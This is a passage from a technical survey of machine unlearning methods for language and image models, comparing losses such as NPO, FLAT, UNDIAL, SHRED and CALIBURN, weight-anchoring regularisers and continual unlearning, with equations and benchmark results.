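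The shrinking multiplier slows the model's drift. Let $s=-\log r$ be the total fall in log-probability. When $s$ is large, the multiplier is roughly $2e^{-\beta s}$. If each step increases $s$ in proportion to the multiplier, $s$ grows logarithmically with the number of steps, whereas under gradient ascent it grows linearly.

NPO still has no end point, since its loss reaches zero only when $r$ does. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) followed gradient ascent and NPO through long training runs on MUSE. NPO removed almost nothing at first, then unlearned briefly, and then collapsed as gradient ascent had. Without retain data, a developer can't see the collapse begin and stop training in time. Zhang and colleagues got their best TOFU results by combining NPO with a retain loss.

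The multiplier also applies to the whole answer. If one token's probability falls by a factor of $10^{20}$ and the others don't change, $r$ is again $10^{-20}$ and the pressure on all the other tokens disappears. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example. After NPO training on the Harry Potter books, the probability of the second part of "Voldemort" had fallen by 100%, while that of "Harry" had fallen by 3% and that of "Snape" by less than 1%.

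### Losses with an end point

With the Jensen–Shannon loss of *Unlearning That Lasts*, the model learns to answer forgotten questions with "No idea". If $q$ is the probability of the next token of that answer, the loss falls from $\log 2$ to 0 as $q$ rises from 0 to 1. Ordinary training on the same answer minimises $-\log q$, equivalent to a KL divergence, which also ends at $q=1$ but has no upper limit. The two losses push on the model's output scores with total strength

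$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q), \qquad \text{Jensen–Shannon: } q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

A model that knows the answer gives "No" a low probability, say $q=0.001$. The KL push is then 2.0, and the Jensen–Shannon push is 0.007, almost 300 times weaker. As $q$ increases, the Jensen–Shannon push rises to a peak of about 0.31 when $q$ is near a third, then falls.

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, KL training damaged the quality of the model's answers early on, and further training did not repair it. Quality stayed steady with the Jensen–Shannon loss. Both runs included a retain loss, but its gradient is zero at the start because the model hasn't yet changed, so it didn't counteract the first large KL steps. A forget-only method has no retain loss to counteract any of its steps, which makes a gentle forgetting loss more valuable. However, these runs don't establish that a gentle loss is enough by itself, and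 the follow-up method in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) still depends on balancing forget and retain losses.

A forgetting loss with a fixed end point can still damage general capability. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) replaces gradient ascent with a loss that reaches zero when every token in the vocabulary has the same score. In Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token would then have a probability of about 0.003%, including the few that would make a grammatical sentence. If the model generalises this to other text, it loses the ability to write grammatically as well as the target knowledge.

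### FLAT: a template answer against the forgotten one

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, choose a more sensible end point. For each forgotten question, their method (FLAT) uses a template answer $y_e$, which may be "I don't know" or an unrelated reply, and raises it against the forgotten answer $y_f$. Let $P_e$ and $P_f$ be the average probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next token in the two answers. The loss is

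$$L_{\mathrm{FLAT}} = -g^*(P_e) + f^*\big(g^*(P_f)\big)$$

The functions come from an f-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences. Any f-divergence equals the highest value, over all functions $g$, of the average of $g$ on one distribution minus the average of $f^*(g)$ on the other. Here $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of the function that defines the divergence, and $g^*$ is the best choice of $g$. For total variation, $g^*(v)=\tfrac12\tanh v$ and $f^*(u)=u$, so

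$$L_{\mathrm{FLAT}} = \tfrac12\big(\tanh P_f - \tanh P_e\big)$$

For the KL divergence the loss is $e^{P_f-1}-P_e$.

Because $P_e$ and $P_f$ are probabilities and can't leave the range from 0 to 1, the loss is bounded. The total-variation version can't fall below −0.38. Averaging probabilities, where DPO adds up their logarithms, also changes the gradient:

$$\nabla P_f = \frac{1}{|y_f|}\sum_i p_i\,\nabla\log p_i$$

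The pressure on each forgotten token therefore shrinks in proportion to the token's probability $p_i$, and FLAT achieves this without a copy of the original model.

Wang and colleagues prove that their estimate of the divergence becomes accurate as the forget set grows. The theorem concerns the gap between template answers and the answers being forgotten, so it guarantees nothing outside the forget set. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) adds that a hand-written template does not estimate what a retrained model would answer. A retrained TOFU model usually makes up a birthday when asked about an author who was not in its training data.

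FLAT has had mixed results in later tests. Pang and colleagues removed 1% of the TOFU authors, only 40 questions, from several models. Llama-2-7B reproduced about as much of the forgotten answers after FLAT as after gradient ascent, and FLAT kept more utility (0.630 against 0.599). With OPT-2.7B, an older open model, FLAT suppressed the forgotten answers much further than gradient ascent did, but the model's overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.88 to 0.50, compared with 0.64 after gradient ascent.

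Yang and colleagues applied FLAT to the biology part of WMDP, using the open model Zephyr-7B. After one pass through the forget data, the model scored 63.6% on hazardous biology and 58.1% on MMLU, both nearly unchanged. After two passes, it scored 25.6% and 27.2%, both close to guessing. A floor under the loss limits how much the predictions on the forget set can change, but the weights can still move far in directions where the retained loss curves steeply.

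### One sentence, token by token

Wang and colleagues write the target by hand. UNDIAL instead takes it from the model's own predictions. At each position of a forgotten text, the original model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dong and colleagues subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the score of the memorised token and train the model to match the adjusted distribution. A token with probability $p$ gets the target

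$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{1-p+p\,e^{-\gamma}}$$

and all the other tokens grow by a common factor. Of all the ways to lower one token's probability to $p'$, this one moves the distribution least in KL divergence. The target is also fixed, so the gradient vanishes when the model reaches it.

SHRED, the method of Hu and colleagues, demotes the memorised token only at the least predictable positions, in four stages:

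1. The original model reads the forgotten text and records a probability for each token. It skips the question, or the opening of a document, where low probabilities only reflect a lack of context.
2. SHRED sorts the remaining positions by probability and marks the lowest share, by default half, for forgetting.
3. At a marked position $t$, it sets the memorised token's probability to zero and rescales the others to form a target $q_t$. At every other position the target is the original prediction.
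4. The model trains on the sum of the KL divergences from all these targets.

With $\mathcal{F}$ for the marked positions and $\pi(\cdot|t)$ for the predictions at position $t$, the loss for one text is

$$L_{\mathrm{SHRED}} = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{F}}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|t)\big) + \sum_{t\notin\mathcal{F}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|t)\big)$$

In practice each sum covers only the highest-scoring tokens at each position, which saves memory.

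One of the answers in TOFU is "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951." The second column gives invented probabilities for a model that has memorised this answer, treating each word or punctuation mark as one token. The other columns show what each method would train the model to predict, with $\gamma=8$ for UNDIAL and the default share for SHRED.

| Token | Original probability | UNDIAL target | SHRED target |
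|---|---|---|---|
| Rajeev | 0.970 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Majumdar | 0.990 | 0.032 | 0.990 |
| was | 0.980 | 0.016 | 0.980 |
| born | 0.990 | 0.032 | 0.990 |
| on | 0.960 | 0.008 | 0 |
| June | 0.900 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.850 | 0.002 | 0 |
| , | 0.999 | 0.251 | 0.999 |
| 1951 | 0.880 | 0.002 | 0 |
| . | 0.995 | 0.063 | 0.995 |

Gradient ascent has no column because it has no target. It pushes each token's score down with strength $1-p$, so at first the push is 0.15 on "9" and 0.001 on the comma. As the probabilities fall, the push on every token grows towards 1, including on "was" and "born".

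UNDIAL stops, but its target makes "was" a bad continuation of a person's name, when it is a good continuation of almost any name. SHRED leaves "was born" alone and removes the date. At the position of "9", it removes that token's probability and rescales the remaining 15% to sum to 1. If the original model gave "12" a probability of 0.03, the new target is 0.20, so the model learns to make its own next-best guess. However, SHRED demotes five of the ten tokens and the date accounts for only three, so it also demotes "Rajeev" and "on".

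Something similar may have happened in Hu and colleagues' real example. When asked for Majumdar's birth date, their unlearned model answered that "the celebrated Author" was born on March 25, 1951. The answer omits the name and gets the day and month wrong, but the year is still correct, possibly because SHRED demotes "1951" only when it follows the true words "June 9", which the unlearned model no longer writes. The model also states the false date confidently, which raises a separate question about honesty.

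For texts that people might paraphrase, Hu and colleagues use a stronger version. At each marked position, it removes the memorised token and the most likely tokens that together cover 90% of the probability. This blocks synonyms, but also most sensible continuations.

### What UNDIAL and SHRED preserve

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on passages that GPT-Neo 125M, a small model, had memorised from its training data. At a moderate setting, UNDIAL halved the model's tendency to reproduce them. The model's score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell only from 0.718 to 0.674. NPO did equally well at that level of forgetting.

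UNDIAL and NPO differed more when forgetting was stronger. With $\gamma=10$, UNDIAL cut the tendency to about a tenth of its original value, and MAUVE fell to 0.450. NPO removed slightly less, yet MAUVE fell to 0.026. UNDIAL's average on six multiple-choice tests fell only from 50.3% to 49.9%, so these tests didn't detect most of the damage to the model's writing. A variant of UNDIAL that trains only on nouns and names gave a better balance between forgetting and writing quality. It applies no loss to the other words, whereas SHRED trains the model to keep its predictions on them.

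Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with gradient ascent and with methods that use a retain set. They used TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and Hubble, a suite of models trained from scratch on data with known texts inserted. The Hubble column below covers inserted facts about people and things. In each cell, the first figure measures remaining target knowledge (lower is better) and the second measures utility (higher is better).

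| Model | TOFU | MUSE-News | MUSE-Books | RWKU | Hubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.990 / 0.627 | 0.584 / 0.552 | 0.594 / 0.669 | 80.1 / 63.5 | 1.000 / 0.501 |
| Retrained | 0.148 / 0.612 | 0.208 / 0.550 | 0.289 / 0.745 | none | 0.119 / 0.515 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.181 / 0.454 | 0.178 / 0.431 | 0.030 / 0.196 | 8.1 / 24.5 | 0.394 / 0.503 |
| NPO with retain data | 0.294 / 0.557 | 0.269 / 0.454 | 0.250 / 0.446 | 50.6 / 60.5 | 0.964 / 0.503 |
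| CEU with retain data | 0.002 / 0.630 | 0.180 / 0.418 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 26.5 / 58.2 | 0.430 / 0.501 |
| SHRED | 0.055 / 0.637 | 0.202 / 0.389 | 0.237 / 0.519 | 27.7 / 56.5 | 0.113 / 0.512 |

CEU (cross-entropy unlearning) is a standard baseline. On Hubble, SHRED is the only method in the table that matches retraining on forgetting, and it does so without lowering its score on MMLU, the utility measure there. On MUSE-Books, SHRED beats NPO on both forgetting and utility without using any retain data.

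SHRED's weakest result is on MUSE-News, where knowledge of the retained articles falls about 30%, from 0.552 to 0.389. Gradient ascent forgets slightly more on this benchmark and keeps more of the retained knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' claim that SHRED has the best trade-off on all four benchmarks. SHRED does better on a third measure, which tests whether an outsider can tell that the forgotten articles were in the training data. The ideal score is zero, and SHRED scores −12 to gradient ascent's −66.

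On RWKU, utility falls from 63.5 to 56.5. CEU with retain data does slightly better than SHRED on both measures. Gradient ascent removes far more of the target knowledge, but it also removes most of the model's other abilities.

The TOFU figure looks better than the original model's because gains in real-world knowledge offset a loss on the retained fictional authors. Knowledge of those authors falls from 0.99 to 0.74, while knowledge of real authors rises from 0.07 to 0.25 and knowledge of world facts from 0.02 to 0.11. Training on TOFU's invented biographies had suppressed this real knowledge, and unlearning some of them brought part of it back. A developer who removes something from an ordinary model can't expect that gain. For deployment, the result that matters is the loss on the retained authors, who are the material most similar to the forget set.

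Varying the share of demoted tokens gives the clearest evidence that the unmarked positions help. Demoting 10% kept most of the utility but caused little forgetting. Demoting all of them, which is nearly the same as UNDIAL, gave the worst trade-off, and demoting 50% to 75% worked best. On TOFU, utility stayed within 0.02 for tens of thousands of extra steps, so stopping at the right moment matters less for a developer who can't measure retained loss. Training only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), a common way to save memory, lowered utility by about eight points compared with training the whole model.

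### CALIBURN: tapering each token separately

Yang and colleagues keep NPO's idea of a shrinking multiplier but apply it to one token at a time. They also replace the original model's probability in NPO's ratio with $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of the token. The multiplier becomes

$$w = \beta\,\frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta+(1-p)^\beta}$$

With $\beta=2$, $w$ is 1.98 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.02 for one with probability 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier is $p$, and the gradient is the one FLAT uses to lower the average probability of the forgotten answer.

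CALIBURN's weighting should help when the forget set contains things the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* traced most of gradient ascent's damage to such examples. NPO starts with a multiplier of 1 on all of them because it compares the model with its own earlier state, whereas CALIBURN starts with a small multiplier on any name or date the model couldn't have predicted.

Yang and colleagues compared forget-only methods on WMDP, using Zephyr-7B, and on the Harry Potter books, using Llama-3.2-3B. SimNPO is a version of NPO that adjusts for length and doesn't use the original model as a reference. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous text, is listed both with and without retain data. FLAT uses template answers in addition to the forget data. Each cell gives the score on the target, then the score on MMLU. Guessing yields 25% on WMDP.

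| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 / 58.1 | 44.0 / 58.1 | 40.0 / 60.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 / 25.3 | 33.8 / 48.8 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| NPO | 62.7 / 56.9 | 36.9 / 55.3 | 25.2 / 54.8 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 / 47.4 | 34.2 / 54.3 | 6.9 / 51.8 |
| FLAT | 25.6 / 27.2 | 24.5 / 23.2 | 5.4 / 50.1 |
| CALIBURN | 28.4 / 51.4 | 28.7 / 53.0 | 2.3 / 52.2 |
| RMU without retain data | 25.8 / 25.5 | 24.6 / 25.5 | not tested |
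| RMU with retain data | 31.9 / 57.2 | 26.9 / 57.8 | not tested |

Of the forget-only methods here, CALIBURN best balances forgetting and general capability, but it still loses five to eight points on MMLU. RMU loses one point or less with retain data and destroys the model without it. A good forgetting loss therefore closes much of the gap between RMU with and without retain data, but not all of it.

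The ranking also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, SatImp, another method that weights tokens separately, scored 3.0 on the Harry Potter questions and 70.1 on MMLU, while CALIBURN scored 0.8 and 66.6. Yang and colleagues gave every method a retain loss on TOFU, so those results don't show how the methods perform with only a forget loss.

The contents of the forget set can matter as much as the loss. When Yang and colleagues replaced the full text of the books with 132 short questions and answers, CALIBURN's target score fell to 0.7 and MMLU dropped by 1.4 points instead of 8.3. They then changed one part of the method at a time, using the same questions. Comparing against the original model instead of $1-p$ left the target score at 21.2, and weighting whole answers instead of tokens left it at 35.0, so both parts contribute to the forgetting.

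In Hu and colleagues' own test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, SHRED lowered accuracy by only 3 to 5 points. Only 46% of the correct answers shared at least one longer keyword with the forget texts, and of five matches the team examined, one reflected real shared knowledge. They estimate that the texts teach the answers to 10–15% of the questions. Five matches is a tiny sample, but if the estimate is roughly right, a method that brings accuracy close to guessing must be suppressing a broader ability than the forget texts teach. CALIBURN's loss of five points on MMLU in that experiment fits this explanation.

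### Can predictable words stand in for general ability?

SHRED relies on the assumptions that the least predictable tokens carry the information to forget and that the predictable ones represent what the model should keep.

The first can be checked roughly using the probabilities that Yang and colleagues list for 29 tokens in answers about Harry Potter. They labelled 14 of these tokens as specific to the books and 15 as ordinary. The 14 least predictable tokens include nine of the book-specific ones, so the rule does better than chance. But they also include "the" and "a", and they leave out "Snape" and "Ron", which the model predicted with more than 99% confidence. This is probably a harder test for the rule than a typical deletion request, because SHRED sorts tokens within a single text rather than across several answers, and a famous name is easier to predict than a private person's address.

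The second assumption matters more for general capability. Keeping a prediction fixed constrains the weights only as far as they affect that prediction. For example, keeping the prediction of "was born" fixed discourages weight changes that would break English sentences about people. But a change that ruins long multiplication without affecting biographies leaves every term of the loss the same. The predictable tokens can show which weight directions have high curvature for text like the forget set, but not for other kinds of text.

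The experiments are consistent with this limit. SHRED's model still writes fluent sentences about TOFU's retained authors, but it has lost a quarter of its knowledge of them. The forget set contained the same kinds of sentence but not those authors' details. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, the model should keep every fact outside the forget set, and nobody can list all of those facts. The 400 answers in SHRED's TOFU forget set are a very small, very uniform sample of them.

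The effects on arithmetic, code and refusals are largely untested. Hu and colleagues' utility score for RWKU combines MMLU, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, two tests of factual accuracy and a measure of fluency. They report no separate score for arithmetic or programming and don't test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A combined score can hide a large loss in one skill. After Yang and colleagues used FLAT to remove Harry Potter from a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, its MMLU score fell by 1.4 points, but its score on ARC-Challenge, which tests scientific reasoning, fell by 10.2.

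How much general capability the predictable tokens protect also depends on the forget set. WMDP's cybersecurity texts come from GitHub, so holding the model's outputs fixed on their predictable tokens should preserve some programming ability. A set of biographies contains no code, and neither forget set is likely to contain a harmful request followed by a refusal. To protect skills missing from the forget set, a developer would also have to hold the model's outputs fixed on other text, which the model itself could generate.

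## Anchoring the weights to the original model

Anchoring adds a penalty that keeps the model's weights, rather than its predictions, close to their original values. The penalty needs no text, so it covers every ability, including those the forget set doesn't use. But it doesn't distinguish the weights used for arithmetic from those used for biographies.

### The penalty and its strength

The usual form of anchoring adds the squared distance from the original weights to the forgetting loss:

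$$\min_{\theta}\; L_f(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$$

The L2 penalty uses the squared distance between the current weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. The L1 penalty instead uses the sum of the absolute changes, $\gamma\sum_i|\theta_i-\theta_{0,i}|$. In both cases, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the forgetting objective.

The L2 penalty pulls each weight back with a force proportional to the distance it has moved. Gradient ascent has no end point without the penalty, but with it, training settles where this pull balances the push from the forgetting loss. If the push has a constant strength $G$, the weights settle at a distance of $G/\gamma$ from their original values. Doubling $\gamma$ then halves the distance, which cuts the damage from curvature to a quarter if the direction stays the same.

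The L1 penalty pulls each weight toward its original value with strength $\gamma$, however far the weight has moved. A weight stays at exactly that value unless the forgetting loss pushes it harder than $\gamma$, so L1 changes fewer weights. But if the forgetting loss keeps pushing with a constant force greater than $\gamma$, the weight never stops moving.

A developer without retain data can't tune $\gamma$ on the retained loss. They can instead use the strongest penalty that still allows enough forgetting, which selects the model whose weights have moved least. That model is not necessarily the least damaged. The L2 penalty is the curvature term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H_r\delta$ with $H_r$ replaced by $\gamma I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so it accurately approximates the retained loss only under the strong assumption that this loss curves equally in every direction.

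### What the penalty does to two weights

In the two-weight example, the retained loss has 100 times as much curvature along $a$ as along $b$. The forgetting loss is $\tfrac12(1-a-b)^2$, which reaches zero when $a+b=1$. With the L2 penalty, the minimum is at $a=b=1/(2+\gamma)$.

| $\gamma$ | End point $(a,b)$ | Forgetting, $a+b$ | Retained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 12.6 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 3.2 |
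| 8 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The penalty seems to reduce the damage a great deal only because the model forgets less. Training without a penalty passes through (0.1, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.25) before reaching (0.5, 0.5), so stopping it early gives the same models. To complete the forgetting, the developer has to weaken the penalty until training again ends at (0.5, 0.5). The penalty shortens the move without changing its direction, so it doesn't reduce the damage for a given amount of forgetting.

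The L1 penalty doesn't help either. It has the same value at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), where the damage ranges from 50 to 0.5. If forgetting depends slightly more on one weight, L1 puts the whole change into that weight, regardless of how much damage this does. When the condition for complete forgetting is $1.1a+b=1$, the model ends at (0.91, 0) with a retained loss of 41. When it is $a+1.1b=1$, the model ends at (0, 0.91) with a retained loss of 0.4.

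### When a shorter move can help

Anchoring can help at the same level of forgetting only if unlearning without it takes a longer path than necessary. In the example, gradient ascent already takes the shortest path, so anchoring cannot help there. Real training differs from the example in several ways.

Some weight changes may contribute nothing to forgetting. Suppose the model has a third weight, $c$, which doesn't affect the forgetting loss, but the retained loss has a curvature of 100 along it. If noise from small training batches moves $c$ to 0.3, the retained loss rises by 4.5. A penalty pulls $c$ back to zero without affecting forgetting.

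The optimiser can also move the weights further from the original model than forgetting requires. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient so that all the weights move by about the same amount early in training. If forgetting is complete when $a+10b=1$, equal movement ends at (0.09, 0.09), with a retained loss of 0.42. The nearest solution is (0.01, 0.10), with a loss of only 0.01, and training with a weak L2 penalty will eventually reach it. But if the condition is $10a+b=1$, the nearest solution has a loss of 0.49, slightly worse than equal movement. The nearest solution does less damage only if the weights that most affect forgetting have relatively little effect on everything else.

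In a deep network, the combinations of weights that affect the forgetting loss also change during training. The weights then follow a curved path and may end up much farther from the original model than the nearest model that has forgotten the target. Handling several removal requests in a row makes such detours more likely.

### Other ways to limit the change

A cap on the update, $\|\theta-\theta_0\|\le R$, works much like the L2 penalty, except that the developer chooses the maximum distance directly. Early stopping limits the distance by limiting the number of steps, and the developer can decide when to stop using only the forget set. In the two-weight example, both methods produce the same models as the penalty.

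A low-rank adapter freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so the layer computes $Wh+ABh$ from its input $h$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full training. This restricts the change to a few directions but doesn't limit its size, so an adapter can still damage the model more than full training does, as it did with SHRED.

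Selective fine-tuning updates only some of the weights. One common rule scores each weight by $|\nabla_{\theta_i}L_f\cdot\theta_i|$, a rough estimate of how much the forgetting loss would change if the weight were set to zero, and updates the weights with the highest scores. Continual learning instead updates the weights that matter least to old tasks. A score based only on the forget set doesn't measure whether a weight also supports other abilities. *WAGLE* (2024) therefore selects weights that matter for the target and have little effect on other abilities, but it uses a retain set.

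Another approach is to merge models. The developer unlearns each target separately, starting from the original model each time, and averages the resulting weight changes. Each unlearned model stays close to the original, but averaging also shrinks each change, possibly enough to restore the removed knowledge.

All of these methods assume that a smaller or more concentrated change does less damage. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports distances that cast doubt on this. The paper studies whether later fine-tuning revives forgotten knowledge, but it also reports utility straight after unlearning. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, gradient ascent moved the weights by 1.36 and left a utility of 0.384, while NPO moved them by 1.51 and left 0.663. NPO also forgot more. On the 1-billion-weight version, a pruning method that sets selected weights to zero moved the model 109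 times as far as NPO did, yet it forgot slightly more and kept about the same utility (0.494 against 0.487). The pruning method uses retain data to choose its weights, and on the larger model it kept less utility than NPO. Still, judging by distance alone, one would have expected pruning to cause catastrophic damage to both models.

### Twelve requests to an image generator

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* contains the most detailed test of anchoring in unlearning. The researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text. This version could draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object with over 98% accuracy. They removed 12 styles one after another and, in a separate experiment, 12 objects.

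After each request, a classifier checked whether the removed concepts had disappeared and whether the model could still draw 12 styles and 8 objects that were never targets. When the target was a style, results on the 12 other styles measured damage to related concepts, and results on the objects measured damage to unrelated ones.

Both unlearning methods in the main experiments worked well on the first request. One of them, Concept Ablation, trains the model to generate a harmless replacement when prompted for the unwanted concept. After a handful of requests, the model began to lose concepts that had not been targeted for removal, and after 12 it no longer produced meaningful images.

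To find the cause, the researchers compared three procedures:

- Sequential unlearning starts each request from the model left by the previous one.
- Simultaneous unlearning returns to the original model at every request and removes all the targets so far together.
- Independent unlearning returns to the original model and removes only the newest target.

After one request, sequential and simultaneous unlearning had moved the model about equally far from the original. With further requests, the distance grew rapidly under sequential unlearning but stayed nearly constant under simultaneous unlearning, even as the number of targets increased. Independent unlearning moved the model about as far as simultaneous unlearning did. The simultaneous models also kept far more of their other abilities than the sequential ones, but simultaneous unlearning requires a lot of computation because it repeats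 all the earlier work at every request.

To check whether extra training explained why the sequential models moved further from the original weights, the researchers stopped both procedures as soon as 99% of the target images no longer showed the target. By the sixth concept, each had used 2,100 steps in total, but the sequential model had still moved much further. Forgetting therefore did not require the extra distance, so anchoring should help here.

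### How well the regularisers worked

The researchers then added L1 and L2 penalties, selective fine-tuning and model merging to sequential unlearning. These four methods need no retain set. They all reduced the drift and improved retention, and merging had the best overall retention.

At request $n$, their penalty was $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_{n-1}\|_p^p$, with $p=1$ or 2, where $\theta_{n-1}$ is the model left by the previous request. This limits how far the model moves at each request, but not how far it ends up from the original. Twelve equal moves at right angles to each other leave it about 3.5 times the length of one move away, while 12 in the same direction leave it 12 times that length away. If the loss has equal curvature in every direction, the moves in the same direction do 12 times as much damage. Penalizing distance from the original model instead would limit the total distance,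 but that model still contains everything that earlier requests removed, so the penalty would also pull the current model towards restoring that knowledge.

To explain why drift matters, the researchers derive an upper bound on the change in retained loss:

$$|\Delta L_r| \le \|g_r\|\,\|\delta\| + \tfrac12\|H_r\|\,\|\delta\|^2$$

A small move therefore guarantees limited damage if the gradient and curvature are small. But a large move does not have to cause large damage, because the bound uses $\|H_r\|$, the greatest curvature in any direction. The researchers estimated the curvature by adding random noise to the weights and found it very low near the original model, but random noise can easily miss the directions with high curvature. If a model with a billion weights had a curvature of 100 in a thousand directions and zero in the others, this estimate would be about 0.1. Unlearning changes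 the weights in directions that affect particular concepts, so the curvature along its path may be much higher than in a random direction.

When the researchers moved gradually from the original weights to the unlearned ones, pictures of the target concept stayed the same for much of the way and then changed abruptly. A penalty that is slightly too strong could therefore leave the concept fully intact. Merging has the same problem, because each target's share of the average has to stay above its own threshold.

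### Why related concepts need projection

Under every regulariser, the model retained unrelated concepts better than related ones. After the style "Abstractionism" was removed, the model retained other styles less well the more similar their text embeddings were to that of "Abstractionism". An embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a word or phrase.

The researchers trace this to the layers that pass the prompt to the image generator. These layers multiply a concept's embedding $E(c)$ by two weight matrices, and the results determine what the generator draws. If two concepts have similar embeddings, changing the matrices to redirect one will also redirect the other. Penalising the size of the change weakens both effects, but redirecting one concept still redirects the other.

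Their remedy is to remove the part of each update that would affect similar concepts. A language model lists concepts related to the target, the researchers keep those whose embeddings are closest to it, and a matrix $C$ holds these embeddings as columns. The forget gradient $g$ then becomes

$$g' = \big(I - C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top\big)\,g$$

The new gradient is orthogonal to every column of $C$, so updating the weights along it does not change the layer's response to those concepts.

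Projection requires a larger change to the weights. Suppose the target has one neighbour, and their embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The smallest change that redirects the target also shifts the response to the neighbour by 90% as much. With projection, the neighbour's response stays the same, but the matrix has to change 2.3 times as much to redirect the target, or 7.1 times as much at a similarity of 0.99. As in the two-weight example, an L2 penalty would discourage the larger change even though it does less damage.

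Projection retained more of the related concepts than any of the four regularisers, for both styles and objects. In the object experiment, it retained slightly fewer unrelated concepts than selective fine-tuning and merging, and combining it with other regularisers improved the results further. In a smaller test that removed six celebrities from SDXL, a larger image model, merging beat projection.

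This method has no retain set, but it relies on the language model's list for outside knowledge about what to protect. A list of related styles is easy to write, but someone removing knowledge of a pathogen from a language model would need to list the neighbouring biology and find directions in the weights that correspond to it.

### Hundreds of requests to a language model

*FIT to Forget* tests much longer sequences of removals. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 600 items, covering personal details, imitation copyrighted text and harmful claims such as rumours. They trained several open models on all 600 and then removed 300, one at a time. They trained the reference model on only the other 300.

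The table gives scores after the last request, first on MMLU and then on GSM8K.

| Method | Retain data | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 47.3 / 27.3 | 66.0 / 58.8 | 80.0 / 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | no | 27.0 / 0.0 | 24.4 / 0.0 | 45.3 / 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | yes | 27.0 / 0.0 | 24.5 / 0.0 | 68.1 / 0.0 |
| NPO | no | 36.6 / 5.8 | 58.4 / 50.8 | 72.1 / 57.9 |
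| NPO with KL term | yes | 42.7 / 21.2 | 61.2 / 53.0 | 76.5 / 73.1 |
| FIT | for some requests | 47.0 / 26.4 | 65.6 / 57.0 | 79.2 / 74.3 |

The KL term penalises changes in the model's predictions on retain data. Adding it to gradient ascent did almost nothing to preserve the general ability of the two smaller models, while NPO preserved much of it without any retain data. Over a long sequence, the choice of forgetting loss can therefore matter more than whether retain data is used.

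FIT limits drift by filtering out passages that repeat earlier requests, choosing a forgetting algorithm to suit each request, and updating only a quarter of the layers. To choose the layers, it switches each one off in turn, measures how much the loss on the forget text changes, and picks the layers with the largest effect.

When FIT updated all the layers of Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell from 65.6 to 64.0 and GSM8K from 57.0 to 55.0. On the 300 retained items, the model's similarity to the reference fell much more, from 0.71 to 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Updating only a few layers therefore mainly protected the material most like the forget set. Removing the step that chooses the algorithm lowered the similarity to 0.07 and GSM8K to 14.1. That step sends the most influential requests to NPO with the KL term, so part of its benefit probably comes from retain data.

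FIT also warns against too little drift, because knowledge may be easier to recover from a model that has barely changed. Distance is also a poor predictor of recovery. Across 30 unlearned models, Chen and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation (−0.36) between how far a model had moved and how much knowledge further training revived. The correlation was stronger (−0.78) for a measure of whether the update affected weights important to the forget set and spared those important to retained data.

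### Earlier requests make later ones more harmful

Drift accumulates partly because unlearning requests interact. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, call one such interaction cascading degradation. Removing one person's data may partly remove similar data about the person in the next request. If the developer then unlearns the second person's data at full strength, the model changes more than necessary.

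They tested this by removing five groups of TOFU authors one after another, using NPO with a retain loss. Before they removed each group, the model already gave much lower probabilities to that group's answers than it had at the start. They then removed each group separately from the original model, matching the amount of forgetting. Each sequential removal reduced utility more than the corresponding independent removal, and the gap widened over the sequence.

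Their method, ALKN, first fine-tunes a copy of the model to know the forget set better, and then subtracts that change from the weights:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{t-1})$$

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights most for text to which the model assigns low probability, which would include data it had already partly forgotten. ALKN uses softer training targets for such data. It also lowers the learning rate for weights that earlier requests changed, and uses a mask to direct each request's changes towards different weights. The mask favours weights whose change would help with forgetting and also benefit the retained data, so ALKN needs a retain set.

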